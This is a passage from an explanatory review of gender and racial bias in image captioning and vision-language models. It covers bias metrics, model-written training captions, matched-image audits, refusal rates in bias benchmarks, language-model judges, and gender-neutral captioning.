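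The table shows why human captions are a bad pass mark, even though they are the obvious choice. The annotators' captions did worse than VinVL's, so VinVL would pass easily, partly because its captions are bland.

In *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024) argue against a universal pass mark, using captioning as one example. Some blind users want descriptions to include a person's apparent gender, while some transgender and non-binary people object to any system that guesses it. Averaging a measure that rewards accurate gender words with one that rewards leaving them out would hide this disagreement. They propose reporting the measures separately and letting people who know the application decide what matters most. Experts could also rank systems for a particular use if they state which values they prioritize.

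This answers the objection for someone choosing a captioning system for a known purpose. It helps a regulator or outside auditor less, because they may have to judge a general model with thousands of uses. It also moves the hard decision to a committee, and two committees could reasonably disagree.

A partial solution is to treat the measures differently according to how directly they show a harm. Someone can read the 27 captions that may contain a known slight in a few minutes, and a company could reasonably promise to fix every real slight. The 11,328 captions with a possibly unsupported word can't be handled this way. They can help reviewers find problems, but a threshold on their number would mostly reward systems that agree with the annotators about details such as benches and streets.

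Using several measures also adds only so much in this study, because most of them rely on the same parser, dictionary and human labels. When the conversion wrongly maps "controller" to an accountant, the error affects every measure that uses the converted captions. Two of those measures may agree because the captioning system is at fault or because both count the same mistake, and somebody has to read the captions to find out which.

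## Longer descriptions and the training data they become

Researchers designed LIC and the measures they tried on VinVL for captions of about ten words, but vision-language models now often write a whole paragraph. A COCO annotator described one photograph as "A snowboarder in shorts and a t-shirt jumps in the air." For the same photograph, ShareGPT4V, a method that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision, produced a paragraph about "a young man" doing a skateboard trick, with his arms out "as if he's embracing the thrill of the moment". It also described the roof of a building and the clouds. The paragraph adds a gender, an age and a mood that the annotator didn't mention, and it changes the sport from snowboarding to skateboarding.

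*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) lists this example as a case of gender misclassification. Such a mistake can spread to other models because developers now train them on paragraph-long image descriptions like this one.

### Why models write the training captions

Large image collections from the web come with alt-text, much of which describes the picture poorly. *BLIP* (2022) introduced an early remedy in which a captioning model writes a new caption for each web image and a second model removes any text, old or new, that doesn't match the picture. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports that an image generator improved across the board after training on model-written captions.

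In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) used a vision-language model to recaption about 1.3 billion images. They asked it to "be as descriptive as possible", and the average caption became almost five times as long. Image generators trained on the new captions followed complex instructions better.

The new text also loses information. One photograph had the alt-text "Western Kingbird", and the new caption describes a small gray and yellow bird on a branch. When Li and colleagues trained an image-text matching model only on the new captions, it correctly classified 36.0% of a standard set of images, compared with 69.7% for a model trained on the original text. A model trained on 80% original captions and 20% new ones scored 69.2% and was better than the original-text model at finding the right caption for a picture.

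Paying people to write the paragraphs would be slow, and might not produce better ones. *CapArena* (2025) reports human comparisons in which leading models such as GPT-4o matched or beat people at detailed captions, though open models lagged behind. Model-written captions are now commonly used as training data. For *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model write one paragraph for each of the 168 million images they used to train an image generator. Long captions produced a stronger generator than short ones, but it did worse when users typed short prompts. They therefore have a language model expand the prompt first, which means another model could add a gender that the user never mentioned.

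Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can amplify bias, so their new captions could be more lopsided than the captioning model's own probabilities.

### What the extra words contained

Hirota and colleagues compared COCO's human captions with three methods of caption enrichment, meaning the use of language models to make captions more detailed. They applied each method to COCO's training images:

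- ShareGPT4V has GPT-4 Vision describe the image.
- FuseCap runs several vision models, such as an object detector, and has ChatGPT merge their findings with the original caption.
- CapsFusion has BLIP write a caption, which ChatGPT merges with the original.

They counted gender errors and calculated LIC, which measures how much more the non-gendered words in generated captions reveal about gender than those in human captions do. A third measure, recall disparity, compares how often captions mention each kind of object in pictures of men and in pictures of women. The score is the average gap, regardless of which gender it favors. To measure invented objects, they used two versions of CHAIR: the share of captions with at least one invented object, and the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture.

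They then trained BLIP on each set of captions and had it describe COCO's validation images. In the table, the first number is for the training captions and the second is for the output of the model trained on them. Length is in words or pieces of words, and LIC and recall disparity are multiplied by 100.

| Captions | Length | Objects mentioned (%) | Gender errors (%) | LIC | Recall disparity | Captions with an invented object (%) | Mentioned objects that are invented (%) |
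|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 11.3 → 10.9 | 42.6 → 45.7 | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7 | 0 → 3.1 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 → 15.3 | 44.6 → 48.0 | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2 | 2.2 → 4.4 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 → 42.0 | 59.4 → 56.9 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2 | 4.0 → 6.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 → 153.8 | 61.7 → 56.3 | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5 | 5.7 → 6.9 |

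Among the training captions, LIC rises almost linearly with the share of objects mentioned. Hirota and colleagues conclude that making captions more descriptive increases the risk of gender bias. But the trend has only four data points, and COCO's LIC is zero by definition because LIC uses COCO's captions as its standard. COCO's error rate is also exactly zero, which suggests that the gender labels came from the same captions. Length also affects LIC directly, because a 166-word paragraph gives a classifier many more clues than an 11-word sentence, even if every word is accurate and a person writing at that length would have mentioned the same things.

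The other columns fit the claim less well. FuseCap mentions nearly as many objects as ShareGPT4V in captions a quarter as long, yet its recall disparity is 9.9, compared with 24.9 for ShareGPT4V. It also has less than half as many captions with an invented object. ShareGPT4V's higher disparity and more frequent inventions therefore seem to come more from how it writes its captions than from how many objects they cover.

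Neither version of CHAIR is good at catching invented people. An annotator described one COCO photograph as a woman smiling over dinner, and FuseCap added a smiling man with red hair standing nearby. Hirota and colleagues give this as an example of describing someone who doesn't exist. CHAIR would miss the error because it only checks COCO's 80 kinds of object, one of which is "person", and the photograph does contain a person. An error count that searches for words of the opposite gender might flag the caption, but it would record that a woman was called a man, not that a man was invented.

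The abstract reports that models trained on enriched captions amplified gender bias by an average of 30.9% and invention by 59.5%. Both figures compare each model with its own training captions, not with a model trained on ordinary ones. The 59.5% matches the average relative increase in the last column, where CapsFusion's rise from 2.2% to 4.4% counts as 100%. The 30.9% doesn't obviously follow from the published table. In percentage points, the model trained on COCO's human captions worsened more than the other three on every measure of bias and invention except recall disparity, partly because it started from zero.

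There is better evidence that models inherit the faults of their training captions. BLIP had an LIC of 14.3 when trained on ShareGPT4V captions and 17.3 when trained on FuseCap captions, compared with 5.5 when trained on COCO captions. It invented an object in 21.5%, 13.2% and 4.7% of its captions, respectively. Gender error rates varied much less, from 3.1% to 4.8% across all four models.

### Are the best describers the most biased?

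In *LOTUS*, Hirota, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked vision-language models on both the quality of their detailed captions and bias. They gave five small open models the same COCO photographs and the same instruction, "Describe this image in detail". The reference captions were long human descriptions from the Localized Narratives dataset. These would also have been a fairer standard for LIC in the 2024 study.

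LOTUS defines bias as a gap in caption quality between groups. For each measure, such as how many of the reference caption's nouns a model covers, the researchers take the difference between the model's scores on images of women and images of men, and do the same for people with darker and lighter skin. They then rescale these differences and average them, so that a higher score means smaller gaps. The last two columns below show how often the captions used a female word for a woman or a male word for a man.

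| Model | Descriptiveness | Gender score | Skin-tone score | Women: gender named (%) | Men: gender named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 74.0 | 80.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 77.9 | 82.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 75.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 41.0 | 40.7 |

Qwen2-VL, the best describer of the five models, was the least biased on gender and the most biased on skin tone, though InstructBLIP was almost as biased on skin tone. Across the five models, descriptiveness correlated with less gender bias (0.74) and more skin-tone bias (0.65). Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with only five models that requires about 0.88. The gender result depends entirely on Qwen2-VL. Among the other four models, the correlation reverses to about −0.7, so the more descriptive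 ones were more biased on gender.

In Hirota and colleagues' results, Qwen2-VL named the person's gender in about 41% of captions, and the other models did so in 68% to 82%. Qwen2-VL seems to have treated men and women alike by leaving gender out of more than half its captions. This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that detailed captions narrow the gap by mentioning gender for men and women alike. Qwen2-VL used racial terms for 7.0% of people with darker skin and 2.9% of people with lighter skin, while most of the other models rarely used them.

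These results don't contradict the 2024 finding on LIC, because a model can describe men and women equally well and still use stereotyped wording for both. They are harder to reconcile with the 2024 finding on recall disparity, which also concerns what captions mention. One difference is that LOTUS averages over all nouns before comparing men with women, so a model that mentions ties mainly for men and handbags mainly for women can score equally for both. Recall disparity calculates the gap for each object first, so the two gaps add up.

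More detailed descriptions didn't contain more of every kind of invention. Qwen2-VL did best of the five models at avoiding invented objects but worst on FaithScore, which breaks a caption into single statements and checks each one against the image. So a model can get the objects right and still make unsupported claims about them.

LOTUS also recommends models for different kinds of user. It recommends Qwen2-VL for people who want detail and LLaVA-1.5 for those who want to avoid invention and bias, although LLaVA-1.5's published lead on the second criterion is small, at about 0.63 to 0.60. Hirota and colleagues checked the recommendations by having GPT-4o play each type of user and rate the captions, without asking any actual users. The ratings agreed well with the scores, but GPT-4o's instructions were to value much the same things that the scores measure.

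### Captions for 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) produced detailed captions on a far larger scale in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Developers have trained many models on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images with alt-text. The researchers found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label. They drew a red frame around each one, had the model InternVL3-8B describe that person in a paragraph, and told it to stick to objective details. A classifier assigned perceived gender and race.

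They then checked the captions for bias. First, they searched for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief" and "fraud". Depending on the group, between 0.1% and 0.3% of captions contained one. The rate was nearly three times as high for people labelled male as for people labelled female, and twice as high for people labelled Middle Eastern as for people labelled White. Second, they scored each caption's sentiment with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of positive and negative words. Sentiment was lower for men than for women, but higher overall than in the original alt-text. They concluded that the captions are "overall safe".

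Part of this conclusion is reasonable. The model seldom writes about crime, and some of the difference between groups must come from the photographs. Girrbach and colleagues note that pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often show armed conflict. Some of the sample captions are also cautious about gender, including one that describes someone in a green dress as "a person".

But neither count can show that the captions are safe to use as training data. A rate of 0.1% to 0.3% across 200 million captions is 200,000 to 600,000 captions. Some of these may be harmless, because the list includes words that also have innocent meanings, such as "battery", "warrant" and "poaching", and a word may appear on a sign in the picture. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge this but don't estimate how many of the captions are harmful. The list also lacks "gun", "weapon" and "prison", so a caption could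 wrongly say that someone is holding a gun and not be counted.

The sentiment scores are even less informative. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the improvement over alt-text partly to length, since longer captions have more room for positive words. Flattering stereotypes can also score well. A hypothetical caption such as "a graceful woman smiles beside her flowers" would get a good score even if the photograph showed her repairing a fence. Neither test compares a caption with its image, so neither can detect gender errors or unsupported gender words.

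Girrbach and colleagues found more worrying results when they sorted the same captions by topic. Firearms and the military were among the topics most strongly linked with Middle Eastern men, poverty and hunger with Black women, and beauty pageants and pregnancy with White women. The method is noisy, since it also linked Black women with curling and volcanic eruptions, and the links may reflect which photographs people put on the web. Still, it revealed patterns that the crime words and sentiment scores had missed. People could check the captions directly by reading a random sample next to the photographs. An auditor needs images that hold the scene constant to separate the model's contribution from that of the photographs.

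### When the training images are generated too

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports, based on more than two million usable images, that image generators default to depicting men and exaggerate gender norms. Generated images end up on the web, where developers collect training data, so captioning models might become more biased by learning from them.

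*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* tested this by replacing COCO's training images, 20% at a time, with images that Stable Diffusion generated from their captions, until all had been replaced. The experiment tested two captioning models, ClipCap and one called Transformer, on real photographs.

Gender bias showed no consistent trend as generated images replaced real ones. ClipCap's LIC was 3.6 with real images and 3.5 with generated ones, and its gender errors fell slightly, from 5.0% to 4.1%. Transformer's LIC rose from 3.6 to 7.6 when a fifth of the images were generated, then fell to 2.2 when all of them were. Its error rate moved up and down between 10.7% and 14.6%. For skin tone, ClipCap's LIC rose from 1.1 to 3.1, while Transformer's was the same at the end as at the start. Caption quality fell most when the last real images were replaced. ClipCap's CIDEr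 score fell from 105.0 to 102.4 over the first 80% of replacements, and then to 84.6 over the rest.

The study offers two possible reasons why gender bias showed no trend. COCO may already have had the same biases as the generator, and Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which leaves a model less to learn about gender. Newer generators may not blur faces, so the second reason offers little reassurance about them.

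A third possible reason is that the experiment changed only the images and kept the captions people had written. If a caption included the word "man", the image generator's prompt specified a man. The generator may well have also drawn a man by default for "snowboarder", but the captioning model then learned to describe that man as "snowboarder". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training on model-written captions, where the guess about gender is in the text itself. It also covers only one round of training, so it can't show whether small changes would build up over several.

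### More words, more claims

A longer caption can mention what someone is wearing, what they are holding and who is behind them, which a reader who can't see the picture may want to know. But each added detail could be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3% of a model's statements about people have no support in the image, and that its errors are independent. At that rate, a caption with two statements about people has a 6% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a paragraph with fifteen has a 37% chance.

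This trade-off is steeper with some methods than others, as the difference between FuseCap and ShareGPT4V shows. Developers also have practical reasons to prefer accuracy. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) reports that correctness matters more than completeness in captions used to train image generators. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training a captioning model to invent less. The model's captions then worked better as training data than alt-text or other model-written captions.

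However, training a model not to invent details won't necessarily stop it from guessing gender, because checking its descriptions against annotators' labels still rewards any guess that matches them.

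## Comparing descriptions of matched images

When a model describes men as holding tools more often than women, the model may be biased, or the photographs may show more men holding tools. Researchers can separate these causes with matched images, which are alike except for the perceived gender or race of the person shown. If a model calls a man in hospital scrubs a doctor and a woman in the same scrubs, pose and room a nurse, the setting can't explain the difference.

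One pair of captions proves little, because a model that samples its words may describe the same picture differently each time. An auditor therefore collects many descriptions of each image and compares how often a word appears:

effect of gender on a word = P(word | image of the man) − P(word | image of the woman)

Suppose a model writes "doctor" in 70 of 100 descriptions of the man and 40 of 100 descriptions of the woman. The effect is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Repeating the comparison with many scenes shows whether the model produces this gap generally or only in this scene.

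This design needs no reference captions, so annotators' guesses don't affect the result. But it detects only differences between captions, so a model that called everyone "a man" would pass despite being wrong about every woman. Auditors have to check the gender words separately. Matched images also usually show people whose gender is meant to be obvious, so auditors learn little from them about how a model guesses when gender is unclear.

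### Fifty scenes with four people each

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of 200 images showing 50 scenes, each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Fraser and Kiritchenko had the image generator Midjourney make a picture from a prompt such as "a photo portrait of a person cooking dinner", then used its variation command to request the same picture with, for example, a Black woman. They repeated this until they had all four versions and checked by eye that the images were alike, though small differences in the background remained.

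The scenes are ambiguous on purpose. Twenty could show either of two jobs, twenty show everyday activities, and ten could look criminal, such as one with a person in a ski mask who might be a skier or a mugger. Fraser and Kiritchenko tested four open models from 2023: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4.

Their main result on gender comes from the job scenes. They asked each model questions such as "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?" and told it to choose one. An answer scored 1 for the job that more men do, −1 for the job that more women do, and 0 if the model declined or named something else. All four models scored significantly higher for images of men. The models tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses, with a similar split between "sysadmin" and "receptionist" for people wearing headsets.

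These questions supply both jobs, so they don't show what a model would write unprompted. It might just describe "a person in blue scrubs". Fraser and Kiritchenko did analyse free text, but only for the ten crime-related scenes. They used six prompts, which included a plain request for a detailed description, requests for stories, and an instruction to pretend to be the person in the picture. For each image, they joined all of a model's answers into one text and looked for words that were more common for one group than for the other three:

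score = log₂ (word's rate for this group / word's rate for the other three groups)

They examined words that scored above 0.6, which means that the word was at least 1.5 times as common.

The clearest differences involved race, or race and gender together. One scene shows a person in an orange jumpsuit beside a chain-link fence. All four models associated the Black man with crime or prison. Three did so for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. Writing as the white woman, mPLUG-Owl described feeling "comfortable and confident in my orange suit". The free-text responses showed this bias even though direct questions about the ten scenes, such as "plumber or prisoner", had shown no significant racial difference.

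It is harder to tell how much of this would appear in captions, because the analysis joined the answers to all six prompts. "Prisoner" could have come from a story, and LLaVA's lists include "olivia" and "jasmine", probably names it gave to characters. The threshold is also lenient. InstructBLIP wrote roughly 1,000 words per image, so a word it used twice for one group and three times for the other three groups combined would score 1.

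### The same idea with 171,000 images

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used about 171,000 matched images of people at work. Stable Diffusion generated them with a technique that varies the person's traits while keeping the rest of the picture consistent. The largest part has 7,936 sets of 12 images, covering two genders and six racial groups. Other sets vary body type, age or tattoos. Five open models answered several prompts about each image three times, and the study collected over 57 million answers in total. It also collected 78,000 answers per prompt from GPT-4o.

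To measure offensive language, they used Perspective, a program that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. For each set of images, they subtracted the lowest score from the highest. The table shows the average and 90th percentile of this gap for the sets that vary gender and race. "Describe" is a plain request for a detailed description, and "Keywords" asks for five words that describe the person's characteristics.

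| Model | Describe: average | Describe: 90th percentile | Keywords: average | Keywords: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Plain descriptions had small gaps in toxicity, and prompts that asked for a judgment of the person usually widened them. The small gaps are mildly reassuring for captioning, but toxicity is only part of the problem, because a caption can wrongly call a female doctor a nurse without being toxic.

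Some of each gap is also noise. The highest of 12 scores will exceed the lowest even if the model treats everyone alike, because its answers vary at random. Describing one image 12 times would show how large a gap randomness alone produces. How the most toxic text was distributed across groups is better evidence of unequal treatment. Where the gaps were most extreme, images of Black men and women accounted for 40% to 50% of the most toxic answers. Chance alone would give about 17%, since they are two of the 12 groups.

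Howard and colleagues found that word choice differed by gender. The lists of words associated with Black men include "rapper", "basketball" and "jail", while those for Black women include "busty", "bossy" and "sassy". The lists also include words such as "dreadlocks" and "braids", but these may simply describe the hair in the generated images.

Part of the bias seems to come from the underlying language models. Howard and colleagues gave these models a sentence stating the person's attributes and occupation instead of the image. The toxicity gaps in the language models' answers correlated with those of the full vision-language models, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.77.

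### Which differences count as gender

Critics of this kind of test argue that nobody can switch a person's gender and leave the rest of their life unchanged. Howard and colleagues reply that they are changing a picture, not a person. That seems right, but auditors must still decide which parts of the picture count as gender. An image generator prompted for a woman may add long hair, make-up or a smile. A caption that mentions the smile would be accurate, but the audit would count the mention as a difference caused by gender.

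In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues edit only the face in a real photograph, leaving the clothing and background unchanged. This measures only the effect of the face, so a model that relies on dresses to label people as women might pass the test.

### Two audits with ordinary photographs

Other audits use unmatched photographs. Their results are harder to interpret because, as *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports, even small changes to objects or backgrounds can shift the measured bias.

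For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Five vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, each wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph, or 11,200 per model. The researchers also tested Midjourney's description feature. They looked for words that a model used significantly more often for one group than for another.

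Many of the words that differed by gender are about clothes and hair. Descriptions of women more often mentioned blouses, blazers and ponytails, while descriptions of men more often mentioned ties, suits and beards. Most of these words could be accurate. The differences in occupation are more worrying, because each job had as many photographs of women as of men. "Doctor" was typical of descriptions of men for Gemini and LLaVA, and "nurse" or "nurses" was typical of descriptions of women for Midjourney and LLaVA. The photographs may still have contributed, for example if the male doctors more often wore stethoscopes.

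Huang and colleagues also counted words from published lists of stereotypes about each group. Gemini used 17.35 such words per 1,000 in descriptions of women and 9.95 in descriptions of men. The two counts use different lists, so they don't show that Gemini stereotyped women more. Counting words from the women's list in descriptions of men would have given a useful baseline.

*Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala, 2025) is a smaller study of whether models state a gender at all. It used 25 fashion photographs of men and 25 of women. GPT-4o, Copilot and Grok each wrote two Spanish captions per photograph, 300 in all. A photograph counted as neutral only if neither caption stated a gender.

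| Model | Matched the label (%) | Contradicted it (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 2 | 10 |
| Grok | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Copilot | 44 | 6 | 50 |

The table understates Copilot's tendency to avoid stating a gender. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Grok to describe "the person", but this wording consistently produced neutral captions from Copilot, so they asked it to describe "the man or woman" instead. Even with this prompt, which encourages the use of a gender word, Copilot's captions were neutral for 64% of the women (16 of 25) and 36% of the men (9 of 25). These samples are too small to establish a difference between women and men.

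Only four photographs showed someone whose appearance went against gender stereotypes. Each model described three of the four in gender-neutral terms. GPT-4o contradicted the label for the only woman, Copilot contradicted the label for one of the three men, and Grok matched the label for one of the men. The neutral captions fit the idea that models avoid gendered terms when clothing and other cues conflict, but four photographs are too few to establish this. Villalba-Osés and colleagues also treated the dataset's categories as each person's actual gender, although the categories came from a fashion collection, not from the people shown.

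### When a model won't answer

When a model refuses a prompt, an audit has no answer to compare. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, sampled 300 prompts from each of four bias tests. In most of these tests, the model has to judge something a picture can't show, such as which of two people is more intelligent. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

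| Test | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma3-27B | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| ModScan | 49 | 98 | 61 | 63 | 94 |
| VLA-gender | 97 | 98 | 86 | 71 | 90 |
| PAIRS | 52 | 81 | 41 | 61 | 35 |

The last three are open models, so the problem isn't limited to commercial products. It has also grown since 2023, when the four models that Fraser and Kiritchenko tested declined to choose between two jobs at most 14% of the time.

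Hirota and colleagues count answers such as "Unsure" as refusals. For many of these questions, "Unsure" is the right answer. Fraser and Kiritchenko say that an unbiased model may reply that the image doesn't contain enough information. A high refusal rate on PAIRS is therefore partly a sign of good behavior.

Scoring refusals as zero makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose that two invented models answer the doctor-or-nurse question, with "doctor" scored as 1 and "nurse" as −1. The first always answers, and calls 60% of men and 40% of women doctors. The second refuses 80% of the time, but otherwise calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse. Both score 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women, so the test can't distinguish a model with a mild bias from one that rarely answers but always follows the stereotype when it does.

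Refusal rates can also differ between groups. Howard and colleagues asked GPT-4o for keywords about people and found that it refused 4% to 6% of the time for images of obese people, about five times its rate for the other groups in those sets. These refusals made GPT-4o's text look less toxic, but also made its usefulness depend on the person's body type.

Models usually comply with a plain request to describe an image, and Huang and colleagues got usable descriptions from every model they tested. Hirota and colleagues object that ordinary photographs of men and women differ in their settings, so the descriptions will differ even if the model is fair.

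### An unrelated story

The researchers' solution is to ask for something unrelated to the person in the picture. The prompt begins with "I've attached my photo" and then requests a short story about an imaginary person, which must state the character's job, gender, race, age, education, field of study, family situation, economic situation and personality. The photographs come from FairFace, a collection of face images labeled by gender and race, and the researchers matched the male and female sets by race and age.

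None of the models refused. Hirota and colleagues then used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to extract the details of each character. They left the character's gender and race out of the analysis, because a model may reasonably give users a character who resembles them. But they argue that a user's face is no reason to make the character a mechanic or a nurse.

To compare the stories, they used a measure called total variation distance. For a given job, it compares each group's share of the stories with an equal split. With two genders, the rescaled score is simply

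score = 100 × absolute value of (share from male users − share from female users)

Suppose that 40 stories have a mechanic as the main character, 30 of them for male users and 10 for female users. The shares are 75% and 25%, so the score for "mechanic" is the difference, 50. If 20 stories have a nurse, 8 for male users and 12 for female users, the score for "nurse" is 20. If these were the only jobs, the job score would be the average, 35. A model's overall score is the average of its scores for jobs, fields of study, personality, education and family situation.

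GPT-5 scored 14.53 for gender, equivalent to an average split of about 57 to 43. The worst open model, InternVL3.5-14B, scored 48.03, equivalent to about 74 to 26. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than GPT-5, with 14.33, while GPT-4o scored 26.29. For jobs alone, GPT-5 scored 18.87 and InternVL3.5-14B scored 71.67.

Even an unbiased model would be expected to score above zero. The published formula gives every job equal weight and sets no minimum number of stories per job. A job that appears in one story scores 100, since its only story went to a man or a woman. A job that appears in ten stories would score about 25 on average by chance. A model can therefore score higher just by inventing many unusual jobs. Shuffling the users' gender labels and recalculating would show how much of each score is due to chance. Chance seems unlikely to explain a job score of 71.67, but GPT-5's lower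 score is harder to interpret without this check.

### Do the stories tell us anything about captions?

There is a reasonable case that differences in the stories are also evidence of bias in image descriptions. Only the photograph changes between users, so a reliable difference in the stories means that the model links people's appearance with occupations. It could use the same link when describing a woman whose job isn't clear from a photograph. Howard and colleagues' experiment with text in place of images also suggests that some bias comes from the underlying language model, which writes both the stories and the descriptions.

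The stories may become biased in a similar way to captions. If a model gives a female user a female character and then makes her a nurse, the character's gender has influenced the rest of the text. Something similar seems to have happened when Equalizer's captions changed "a man" to "a woman" and added a bikini.

But a caption has to match a picture, while a fictional character has no correct job. A model could make half the women in its stories nurses and still accurately describe a photograph of a woman in a suit. It could also get a perfect score on the story test with very stereotyped stories, as long as it wrote the same mix of stories regardless of who was in the photograph.

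Hirota and colleagues also asked the same models to explain technical terms and answer exam questions, again with a user's photograph attached. Bias scores on these two tasks and the story task barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.11 and 0.21. Since bias in stories barely predicted bias in explanations, it is risky to assume that it predicts bias in captions.

Hirota and colleagues also compared what InternVL3-14B wrote for close-up faces with what it wrote for COCO photographs. The vocabulary changed much more in its plain descriptions than in its stories. They count this as an advantage of the story test, because the background has less influence. It is a disadvantage for captioning, since a good caption should change with the scene.

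So the story test can show whether a model treats its users differently, but it provides only indirect evidence about captions. Plain descriptions of matched images would be more relevant, because models rarely refuse to give them and the objection about different settings doesn't apply. Howard and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way in 2024. The newest commercial model that Hirota and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from 2025, but they didn't report how it describes matched images. The results therefore can't be assumed to hold for the models in use in late 2026.

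### Language models as judges

Nobody can read 57 million answers, and no word list covers every way of suggesting that a woman is less competent. Many auditors now use another language model for part of the reading. It can match "making dinner" with "cooking", and it can separate captions that call the person in the image a nurse from those that only mention a nurse.

How well a language model works as a judge depends on the question. Hirota and colleagues had people choose the more technical explanation in each of 100 pairs, and Qwen3-32B made the same choice in 97. Howard and colleagues gave GPT-4o the harder task of picking out stereotypes from lists of words that models had used unusually often for a group. In a manual check, its precision was 0.82, which means that about 18 of every 100 words it flagged weren't stereotypes but doesn't show how many stereotypes it missed.

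A judge may also share the biases of the model it is judging. GPT-4o was among the models that Howard and colleagues tested, so it judged some of its own output. If it treats a stereotype as ordinary description, it could both use the stereotype and fail to flag it. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may also be biased, rating text about some groups as more toxic. Fraser and Kiritchenko found that models often mention race for Black people but not for white people, which could raise the toxicity scores for descriptions of Black people even when the rest of the text is the same.

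One safeguard is to use several judges. Hirota and colleagues had two other language models extract the details from the stories, and the resulting scores correlated with the original ones at 0.96 or higher. This shows that the results aren't peculiar to one judge, but all three could still share a bias.

An auditor can also hide the person's gender from the judge. Hirota and colleagues left the user's gender out of the judge's instructions, but the judge can still see the character's gender because the stories have to state it. It could then read the same behavior as "caring" in a woman and "dedicated" in a man. For captions, an auditor could hide the gendered words first, as LIC does, though mentions of a beard or a blouse would still be strong clues.

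A judge that usually agrees with people can still give misleading results when the differences are small. On the explanation task, GPT-5's gender score was 3.59, equivalent to a split of about 52 to 48. If a judge got 3% of the comparisons wrong, always in favor of the same gender, those errors alone could produce a score of 6. An auditor therefore needs to know which gender the judge's mistakes favor, as well as how many it makes.

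## Making captions neutral when the image is unclear

Equalizer, which tended to write "person" when gender was unclear, needed retraining with a mask for every person. Researchers have since tried two other ways to stop models from guessing people's gender. One removes gendered words from the training captions. The other edits a finished model so that it writes "person" when the image doesn't make gender clear and keeps "man" or "woman" when it does.

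### Neutral training captions

Bhargava replaced the gendered words in COCO's captions with neutral ones and trained a captioning model on the result. "Man" and "woman" became "person", "boy" and "girl" became "youngster", and "his" and "her" became "its". The replacements were crude. "Guy" also became "youngster", and one altered caption reads "a person is taking a picture of itself in the mirror".

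A model trained like this never writes "man", so the word can't influence the rest of the sentence. Bhargava then added gender back with a separate classifier that received only the part of the photograph containing the person. If a caption mentioned one person, the classifier labeled the largest person in the image. "Person" then became "man" or "woman", or stayed unchanged if the label was "indeterminate".

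Bhargava tested the model on COCO's usual test images and on 182 images that go against COCO's usual gender pairings, such as women with snowboards and men knitting. The table gives CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100. For the neutral comparison, Bhargava replaced gendered words with neutral ones in both the ordinary model's captions and the reference captions.

| Captions and test images | Ordinary training | Neutral training |
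|---|---|---|
| Neutral captions, all images | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| Neutral captions, women in unusual settings | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Neutral captions, men in unusual settings | 73.3 | 86.2 |
| Gender put back, all images | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Gender put back, women in unusual settings | 76.8 | 84.2 |
| Gender put back, men in unusual settings | 70.5 | 82.7 |

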